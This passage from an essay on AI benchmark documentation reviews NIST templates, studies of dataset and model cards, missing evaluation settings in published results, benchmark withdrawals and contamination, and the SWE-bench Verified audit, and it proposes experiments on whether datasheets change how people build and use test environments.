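A company could use the first agent safely by avoiding the 600 difficult layouts, but this would not work for the second. Both agents have the same overall score, and even item-level results from a single run would not show the difference.

A second NIST draft is closer to a datasheet. In July 2026, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, proposed templates for documenting models and datasets, including datasets for evaluation. The dataset template has seven main fields:

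| Field | Status |
|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required |
| Intended use | Optional |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended |
| Evidence of quality and fitness for use | Optional |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional |
| Governance | Recommended |

An organisation could follow the basic template by giving only a name and version that identify the dataset. This is a very low minimum for a benchmark, because evidence that the data are fit for their purpose is optional. Amironesei and Dunietz kept the template flexible to suit every kind of organisation, and they let anyone write a *profile* that makes it stricter for a particular field. The draft includes a more detailed default profile. A profile for benchmarks could make the evidence compulsory and add fields for the grader and the answer key's error rate.

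NIST's draft would cover the delivery game's saved layouts, because they are a collection of data in a shared format, but it has no template for the program that moves the courier. It also leaves out whole AI systems, because NIST considers the practice of documenting them less mature. NIST plans to submit the final version to the international standards process, so the template may eventually have more influence than a voluntary American document usually has. It would still be voluntary unless a law or contract referred to it.

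International guidance has a similar gap. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from a ten-member network that includes the EU, Japan, Kenya and the United States, advises evaluators to write down precisely what each candidate benchmark is claimed to measure and whether the claim is accurate. If they adjust prompts between runs, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. But the guidance excludes tests of agents and refers readers elsewhere, including to the checklist by Zhu and colleagues. Evaluators using simulated environments can therefore use its general advice, but have to look to researchers for advice on resets and sandboxes.

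### What dataset makers wrote before 2025

Two studies from 2024 show how much documentation people wrote under looser rules. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, by Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou, examined 7,433 dataset cards, the pages that describe datasets on Hugging Face. The site suggests a set of sections for each card. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had cards with all the suggested sections, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded.

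Most downloads are of datasets with fuller cards, so users are better served than the second figure suggests. This doesn't prove that fuller cards attract users. Large organisations have more staff to write documentation, and their releases also get more attention. Makers may also improve a card after a dataset becomes popular. They wrote most about what the data were and how they were structured, and least about what to consider before using them. Users can often work out the structure by opening the files, but the makers may be the only people who know about the risks.

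In *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS*, Eshta Bhardwaj and colleagues scored 60 datasets from the NeurIPS track against standards from data curation, the profession of organising and preserving data. The datasets came from 2021 to 2023, when the conference already required documentation but let authors choose its form. The researchers found that the documentation most needed improvement on environmental footprint, ethics and data management. Requiring documentation evidently didn't ensure that it covered every important topic. The eight responsible-AI fields of 2026 address part of the ethical gap, but authors can still complete them all without mentioning environmental footprint.

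### What is missing from published results

The largest recent count covers benchmarks and their results rather than datasets. To test their Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues gathered 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results came from 30 organisations, through leaderboards, testing software and contributions to a shared repository called Every Eval Ever.

| What Reuel and colleagues counted | Result |
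|---|---|
| Results without at least one basic setting | 96.5% |
| Results without the maximum output length | 95.6% |
| Results without the temperature | 93.9% |
| Results on agent benchmarks without an evaluation plan or limits | 100% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Median completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% |

For most tests, the basic settings are just the maximum output length and the temperature. The first three rows imply that at least 93.0% of results lack both (95.6 + 93.9 − 96.5), so adding one missing number would not fix most records.

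The missing settings are more worrying because different organisations often get different scores. Reuel and colleagues could compare several organisations' scores on the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than five percentage points. For GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, published scores range from 84.7% to 98.9%. A reader who knew the settings might be able to explain the gap, or at least decide which score was more relevant.

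Some of these disagreements may be errors in the collection. For example, Llama 3.2 scores 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones. The project's name-matching software was correct for 98.3% of the models in a sample, but even a few mismatches could produce some of the largest differences.

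The 96.5% is an upper estimate of how often the information is unavailable, because it describes only the records in the collection. If a laboratory published its temperature in a report's appendix and the software imported only the table of scores, the setting would count as missing. The temperature also isn't always relevant, since some commercial services don't let users choose it. However, a setting published only in an appendix is little help to someone who consults only a leaderboard.

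Reuel and colleagues had results from both the model's developer and a third party for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the third parties' contained 16.6% of them on average. This suggests that outside testing produces better records, but the 180 pairs are less than 0.4% of the collection, and third parties may be more likely to use software that saves settings automatically.

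### Missing limits for agents

The 100% figure matters most for simulated environments. In the delivery game, the same agent can score 60% or 100% depending on the step limit. If no result on an agent benchmark comes with its limits, a reader can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better agent or a longer test.

A figure of exactly 100% is also a little suspicious. Some makers of environments do publish their limits. Lim and colleagues give a limit of 60 steps for PRISM, and BrowserGym recommends limits for several web benchmarks. It would be surprising if no evaluator had reported one. More likely, the limits appear in papers and code, and neither the evaluators nor the import software copied them into the shared records. That would still be a failure of reporting, but much easier to fix than if nobody had written the limits down.

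Agent benchmarks also get less independent checking. Reuel and colleagues found that the developer was the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Undocumented limits are a particular problem in these cases, because readers have no second score to compare with the first, which might show that something about it was unusual.

### Does 10.7% mean that benchmarks are barely documented?

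The median of 10.7% sounds like a judgment on benchmark makers, but it depends mainly on how many benchmarks the project's software had processed. Reuel and colleagues count how many of 28 fields have an answer, with partial credit for fields that consist of several parts:

completeness = (sum of the 28 field scores) / 28

A score of 10.7% is equivalent to filling in three of the 28 fields. Most of the descriptive fields, such as a benchmark's purpose and limitations, come from cards that Auto-BenchmarkCard drafts from papers and web pages. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card, so the other 424 could get credit for little more than the information attached to their scores.

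The profile of GPT-5 shows how large the difference is. It covers 118 benchmarks. The 64 with a card have an average completeness of 93%, and the other 54 have an average of 11%. Even the 93% is effectively the highest possible score. Two of the 28 fields, a link to a plan registered before the test and a note on whether the benchmark is still active, are empty for every benchmark in the collection, so the most that any benchmark can achieve is:

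26 / 28 ≈ 92.9%

Completeness is therefore close to a yes-or-no measure of whether a benchmark has a card. With 635 benchmarks, the median is the 318th score in order. Since 424 have no card, the 318th is almost certainly one of them. If GPT-5's benchmarks are typical, the average for the whole collection would be about:

(211 × 0.929 + 424 × 0.107) / 635 ≈ 38%

That is more than three times the median. If the software produced equally full cards for another 107 benchmarks, 318 would have one, and the median would rise from about 11% to about 93% without benchmark makers having to write anything.

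The figure is still some evidence about makers. Some of the 424 benchmarks may have no paper or web page, and software can't draft a useful card for those. Reuel and colleagues don't report how many there are. One could check by choosing 50 of the 424 at random, searching for their papers and filling in the 28 fields by hand. The original reading would be right if most stayed near 11%, but if most reached 80%, the problem would be collecting documentation that already exists.

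A full card can still be poor documentation. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers might present a high score as evidence of a rigorous test. The EvalEval Coalition encourages benchmark makers to raise their completeness score by filling in their goals, scoring rules and limitations, but a maker who enters "none known" under limitations would get the same credit as one who spent a week looking for them.

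## Does documentation change how benchmarks are used?

Even a complete and accurate datasheet helps a benchmark's users only if someone acts on it. Gebru and colleagues hoped that datasheets would help people select more suitable datasets. Documentation could also affect how makers design a benchmark and how users treat its test questions. Direct research is limited mainly to one small experiment on readers of documentation, one interview study of its writers and one trial with model cards. Evidence that users ignore stated limits is easier to find.

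### Four possible effects

| Effect | Example in the delivery game | Evidence it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Makers change the benchmark | While answering a question about resets, the makers find an old parcel at the door and fix the program | Teams assigned at random to answer the questions during or after the design work, and outsiders who count the remaining faults |
| Users notice problems | A reader sees that a 50-step limit is too short for 40% of the layouts | Readers who randomly receive the document or not, and faults that the researchers already know about |
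| Users choose differently | A company picks a test with larger maps | A choice between tests, one of which is clearly more suitable |
| Users obey stated limits | A laboratory keeps the 2,000 test seeds out of its training | Records of use before and after the makers state the limit, and a similar benchmark without one for comparison |

One effect can occur without the others. Makers might fix a fault before release, and readers would never know about it. A researcher might notice that an answer key is unreliable but still report the score because competing papers all report it.

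### Do readers notice more problems?

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested the effect of datasheets in an experiment with 23 people who work with machine learning, and published the experiment as an article in 2021. Each participant received a brief from a fictional chain of jewellery shops, which wanted software to detect faces and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Everyone also received 171 photographs, which Boyd had selected so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet.

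The participants spent about 25 minutes planning how to use the photographs, thinking aloud as they worked. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

| When the participant first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11 people) | Without one (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
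| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Of the participants with a datasheet, 64% raised an issue while they worked, compared with 33% of those without one. The difference is large, but with so few people it could easily be due to chance. If datasheets had no effect, a split at least this uneven would turn up in about 22% of such experiments. The dissertation's abstract says that people with datasheets also noticed issues earlier, but Boyd reported no times because the moment of recognition was too hard to identify.

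The sessions make a real effect more plausible. Ten of the 11 opened the datasheet without being prompted, although three complained about its length, and four raised their first issue while reading it. Even a "No" in answer to a good question can evidently be useful. One participant had been dismissing most of the questions as irrelevant to the job, but after reading that nobody had analysed the dataset's effects on the people in it, said, "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable."

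But all 12 participants without a datasheet also named an issue by the end of the interview, eight of them only after Boyd began asking questions. Asking a well-timed question might therefore achieve much of what a datasheet with fifty answers does, with far less work for a benchmark's makers.

The effect could be larger or smaller for benchmarks. Boyd wrote a frank datasheet, which disclosed that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white. Benchmark makers may disclose less, which would reduce the effect. But many participants already knew about bias in face recognition, and the sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd. News coverage would not alert readers to a wrong answer key or a parcel left over from the last episode. Readers without documentation would probably miss such faults more often, so a frank datasheet could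 make a bigger difference.

### Do makers change anything?

For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company, asked them to answer the template's questions about a dataset they had recently worked with, and then interviewed them again.

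Only one of the 11 completed datasheets that the researchers analysed was consistently detailed. Its writer spent five to six hours on it, one or two writing the answers and the rest recording where the company already kept the information. Building a benchmark takes far longer than an hour or two, so lack of time can't fully explain the thin answers in the other datasheets. One participant gave another reason: "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

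The question about unsuitable uses could do the most to prevent misuse, but it got some of the weakest answers. Five participants answered some version of "no", and others listed only what company policy prohibited. Heger and colleagues concluded that the participants cared more about whether they were allowed to use a dataset than about whether they should. Some participants did find the exercise thought-provoking, and one began thinking about other datasets while filling in the form. Gebru and colleagues wanted datasheets to prompt this kind of reflection, though reflection alone doesn't change any data.

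The study by Heger and colleagues couldn't have shown much change, and they say it is not an evaluation of datasheets. Answering the questions early is supposed to make creators reconsider their plans, but the participants described datasets they were already working with. They also received every question in one 15-page document, without the guidance on when to answer each one. Ten of the 14 chose data that change continuously, which the template suits badly. Two of the researchers had co-written "Datasheets for Datasets", so they had no obvious reason to make the form look bad. The results are good evidence of what busy people write when they receive the form late, but they provide little evidence about the effect of giving it to them early.

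The best evidence that makers improve their data therefore still comes from the case studies by Pushkarna and colleagues, who worked alongside the teams. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) tries to replace that kind of help with software that nudges data scientists to consider the contents of a model card while they are still developing the model, which is at least the right time.

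Given the findings of Heger and colleagues, datasheets probably help much less in ordinary use than they did in Boyd's study, where participants had a detailed one to read. If only one datasheet in eleven were that good and the others had no effect, Boyd's gain of about 30 percentage points would shrink to an average of about three. That estimate is too low, since even a bare "No" helped one reader.

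Readers may not rely on the document. One practitioner told Heger and colleagues that most people glance at the team's wiki page and then set up a meeting to ask questions. Someone who downloads a public benchmark five years after its makers have moved on cannot set up such a meeting.

### Do users choose differently?

Four of Boyd's participants suggested replacing the photographs with another dataset, and all four had a datasheet. If datasheets had no influence, that would happen only about 4% of the time. However, one participant without a datasheet considered the more drastic step of stopping the project. If that person is included, four of the five had a datasheet, and a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 13% of the time. These were also only suggestions in an exercise, where nobody had to find another dataset or explain the delay to a client.

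*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) studied real choices, although of models rather than datasets. Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models in October 2022. Only 42.8% had a model card, but those models received 90.5% of all downloads.

As with dataset cards, this doesn't prove that cards attract users, because the same pattern can appear when they have no effect at all. Suppose a site has two kinds of makers:

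| Maker | Models | Share with a card | Downloads per model, with or without a card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 1,000 | 90% | 1,000 |
| Hobbyists | 9,000 | 30% | 10 |

Only 36% of the models have a card, and the share of downloads that goes to them is:

(900 × 1,000 + 2,700 × 10) / (1,000 × 1,000 + 9,000 × 10) ≈ 85%

In this example, though, a hobbyist who added a card would not gain any downloads. There are signs of a similar split on Hugging Face. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 67% of the cards have a section on how to cite the work, compared with 14.4% of all cards. This suggests that research groups wrote many of the popular cards.

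### An experiment with 42 model cards

To test for a causal effect, Liang and colleagues added cards themselves. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a new card for each, which took about 40 minutes and came to almost 600 words on average. They then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, and did the same for 92 similar models that they left alone. The effect of the cards is the difference between the two changes:

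effect = (change in models with new cards) − (change in models left alone)

The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups, such as a general rise in the site's traffic. The researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart:

| | Models | Change after adding a card | Change in models left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 7 November 2022 | 26 | +2.2% (95% interval −1.5% to 5.9%) | +2.4% |
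| Week of 14 November 2022 | 16 | +29.0% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%) | No significant change |

The larger batch therefore shows no effect, while the smaller one shows a considerable effect. Liang and colleagues suggest that American Thanksgiving reduced downloads of the first batch. This is not convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and a holiday should have reduced downloads of the comparison models too.

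The difference may be due more to the small number of models. Downloads can jump for reasons unrelated to a card, such as a popular tutorial. If one model's downloads rise fivefold, that alone adds 25 percentage points to the average change in downloads for a batch of 16. The trial is reasonable evidence that a good card can sometimes increase downloads, but not that it usually does. Liang and colleagues call for larger, randomised studies.

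Download counts also don't show whether people made better choices. If a card warns that a model is unreliable on medical text, a hospital that reads the warning should choose another model, and downloads should fall. A card that raised downloads by 29% might have helped people find a suitable model, or it might just have made the page look more professional. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have needed to know who downloaded each model and why.

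### From model cards to benchmarks

People choose models and benchmarks for different reasons. A developer who needs a model to summarise letters can pick whichever works best, and it hardly matters what anyone else uses. But a benchmark score is little use without other scores to compare it with. A laboratory might learn from two datasheets that the less popular benchmark has a much better answer key, but if its rivals have published results only on the popular one, it still has a strong reason to use that one.

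For this reason, documentation probably has less influence on the choice of a benchmark than on the choice of a model. A company that tests models for its own purposes may be an exception. It can run every candidate itself and doesn't need published scores, so it could act on a datasheet straight away.

Downloads would be an even worse measure of success for benchmarks. A laboratory can download a test once and report scores on it for years. If documentation revealed that a benchmark was faulty, the best result would be that people stopped using it.

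### Do users obey stated limits?

Researchers kept using the DukeMTMC dataset after it was withdrawn, even though withdrawal is the clearest limit a dataset's makers can set. The dataset contained surveillance video recorded in 2014 by eight cameras on Duke University's campus. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) reports that researchers used the footage without the consent of the people in it, and that the dataset went offline on 2 June 2019 after an article in the *Financial Times*. Copies and derived versions remained freely available. According to a blog post, *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020), more than 135 papers used the data after the withdrawal.

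That number shows that people kept using the dataset after it was withdrawn, but not how much the withdrawal reduced its use. Some of the research must have been under way before June 2019, and nobody knows how many papers would have used the data if it had not been withdrawn. If 300 papers would have used it, the withdrawal prevented more than half of the use, but if only 140 would have, it prevented almost none.

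In 116 of the papers, or about 86% if the total was 135, researchers used datasets derived from DukeMTMC, so a notice on the original page would not necessarily have reached them. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cite DukeMTMC, Labeled Faces in the Wild or MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs, and identified derived datasets as one of the main ways in which ethical problems arise after release. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report* of February 2022, derived datasets often lose the warnings that came with the original.

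The evidence of a decline is weaker for MS-Celeb-1M. Peng and colleagues found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that still used it after its withdrawal. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four in December 2022. But those four came from a Google search, run after a search on GitHub itself had turned up nothing useful, and it may have missed some. The fall from 21 to four could reflect a change in behaviour or just a different search.

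### Limits that get lost

Some users violate a dataset's terms of use without ever having seen them. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced the sources and licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets and, when they did list one, got it wrong more than half the time. A company might check the listed licence before testing a commercial product, see that it permits any use, and still violate the terms the dataset's makers set.

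The limit has to accompany every copy of the data, because neither a more careful reading of the hosting page nor better wording in the original datasheet would have helped that company. Makers could include the licence and the list of unsuitable uses in the download, and anyone who publishes a derived version could copy them. The initiative's tool automatically generates a summary of sources and licences, which should make this easier for people who combine dozens of datasets.

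Benchmark data can end up in training data even when its files include a warning against this. BIG-bench is a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Its makers put a notice in the task files that benchmark data should never appear in training data, along with a canary string so that developers could filter the files out. But in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally been mixed into the model's training data, and it left the benchmark out of its reported results.

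So the request failed to keep the tasks out of training. OpenAI avoided a misleading score by checking for contamination, but it doesn't say in the report whether the string helped. A canary string also works only if developers filter for it and everyone who copies the tasks keeps it. Three years later, OpenAI called for "strict adherence to canary strings" when developers filter their training data.

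### Two notices that changed practice

SWE-bench, a test of programming on real software projects released in 2023, is a more encouraging case. OpenAI found that some of the benchmark's tests rejected correct repairs, some problem descriptions were too vague, and some tests could fail just because of how a computer was set up. It had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and, in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), released 500 that had passed. The new version soon became standard in announcements of new models.

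On 23 February 2026, OpenAI, one of the largest AI developers, published its audit of SWE-bench Verified and stopped reporting scores on it, citing faulty tests and contamination. It asked other developers to do the same and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark.

The audit is also a good template for error reports because readers can check its examples. In one problem, the original repair fixed three separate faults in a piece of mathematical software. The description given to the model mentions only one, but the tests check all three. A programmer can confirm this in a few minutes without trusting OpenAI, which matters because OpenAI competes with other companies on these scores.

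Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of models, still lists SWE-bench Verified but labels it "Flawed" on the benchmark's page. It uses the 484 problems that work on its systems, and it made major improvements to its software for the benchmark in the same month that OpenAI abandoned it. The label may not be a response to OpenAI's audit, because Epoch AI also refers to a review of its own. A warning next to the scores may be a sensible compromise, since it keeps old results comparable and reaches people who would never open a datasheet.

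### The document, the leaderboard or the corrected version?

In both SWE-bench cases, a description of the faults arrived together with something else to use. The other cases had different combinations:

| Case | What the makers or critics published | What they offered instead | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 2024 | A report of faulty tests and descriptions | A corrected version | Developers adopted the corrected version |
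| SWE-bench Verified, 2026 | An audit and a call to stop reporting scores | A different benchmark | OpenAI switched; Epoch AI kept the test with a warning |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | A list of six wrong labels | Nothing, and a request not to correct them | Scores stay comparable, and so do the errors |
| DukeMTMC, 2019 | A withdrawal | Nothing | Use continued, mostly through derived datasets |

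The pattern suggests that a corrected version does more than a warning to change which benchmarks researchers use. Researchers who learn that a benchmark is faulty still need a score to publish, and a corrected version gives them one. Reviewers will also recognise the corrected version if it keeps the old name with a word added.

Four cases can't establish this, and they differ in other ways. People routinely compare OpenAI's scores with those of its rivals, so its choice of benchmark puts pressure on them that a university's choice would not. In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified also rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. Developers often lose interest in a test when progress slows, and some might have stopped using SWE-bench Verified without any audit.

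OpenAI also investigated, wrote the report and made the decision itself, so the audit doesn't show a reader changing course because of somebody else's documentation. The investigation probably did more than the report to change OpenAI's practice. A better test of the report would be to record which benchmarks twenty other developers used in the six months before and after 23 February 2026, and to compare the change for SWE-bench Verified with the change for an unaudited programming benchmark of similar age and difficulty. If use of SWE-bench Verified fell much faster, the drop could be partly attributed to the report.

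A new version doesn't always replace the old one. Most Atari benchmarks still use version 4 of the environments, although version 5 exists. Corrected versions can also fail. SWE-bench Verified was a repaired version of SWE-bench, and its makers abandoned it after about eighteen months. OpenAI describes SWE-bench Pro as "not perfect" and has found some contamination in it, though less than in SWE-bench Verified.

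Leaderboards may be the most promising place for a notice, because users see them when they compare scores. The record format designed by Reuel and colleagues has a field for whether a benchmark is active, deprecated or superseded, which could show OpenAI's recommendation to everyone who looks up a score. However, the field stays empty unless someone volunteers the information.

### What about environments?

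None of these studies tested whether documentation changes how people use a simulated environment. Boyd's participants worked with photographs, Heger and colleagues' participants worked with company data, and Liang and colleagues studied models. Work on newer forms of documentation has not tested this either. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the information they need, and Hofmann and colleagues describe the benefit of their automatic benchmark cards as potential.

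The closest example is CVE-Bench, where Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to find and fix a fault in the grading. This shows that a good set of questions can lead people to improve an environment. But it is a single case, and Zhu and colleagues wrote the checklist themselves, so other makers might benefit less from it.

### An experiment for users

The delivery game would suit a direct test. Researchers could ask people who build or evaluate AI agents to choose between two environments for a courier company whose routes take up to 60 steps. One is the delivery game, which is famous and has a long leaderboard, but has a 50-step limit and a fault that sometimes leaves an old parcel at the door. The other is obscure, but it is clearly the better choice because it has a 100-step limit and resets properly.

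All the participants would get the code and a short paper on each environment. The researchers would then divide them at random into four groups:

| Group | What they also receive |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | One question: "What could make these scores misleading?" |
| 3 | A datasheet that answers the original fifty questions |
| 4 | The same datasheet with added answers about limits, resets, randomness and the grader |

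Comparing groups 3 and 4 would show whether the facts missing from the template matter to readers. Group 2 is included because Boyd's interviews suggest that a single question might work almost as well as a long document. Half of each group, again chosen at random, would see the word "flawed" next to the delivery game's scores, to separate the effect of the document from that of the leaderboard.

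The researchers would record which faults each participant noticed, which environment the participant chose, and how long it took. They should also count false alarms, since a long document might make people suspicious even of the environment that works.

The same sessions could measure whether people follow the datasheet's instructions, which is much easier to observe in an environment than in published papers. The datasheet would state that seeds 8,001 to 10,000 are only for testing, and the same notice would be in the code for groups 1 and 2. Participants would then train a simple agent. Because every episode starts with a seed, the program could record which seeds each person used, so researchers could check directly whether anyone had trained on the test seeds instead of guessing from a suspiciously high score.

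Boyd's results give an idea of how many people this would take. If a share p₁ of one group notices a fault and a share p₂ of another, the usual formula for the size of each group is:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. With Boyd's shares of 4/12 and 7/11, each group needs about 39 people, more than three times as many as Boyd had. If the true difference is only half as large, each group needs about 160. Boyd paid participants $40 for an hour, so four groups of 160 would cost $25,600. That is small compared with the effort of documenting hundreds of benchmarks in a way that may not work.

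### An experiment for makers

The effect on makers needs a separate trial, because an environment's design is finished by the time users see it. A university course would be a practical setting. Forty teams could each build a small delivery game from the same brief. A random half would receive the datasheet questions on the first day, and the other half only after they had finished coding. Both halves would complete a datasheet, so any systematic difference between the two groups' games would come from when they received the questions.

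Experts who didn't know which team was which would run the same checks on every game before the second half of the teams saw the questions. They would look for leftover parcels, impossible layouts, and graders that reward a courier who never moves. Clearly fewer faults in the games from teams that saw the questions early would be the first solid evidence that writing a datasheet makes people build better tests. If both groups had about the same number of faults, makers could reasonably leave the routine answers to software and spend the time on testing the environment.
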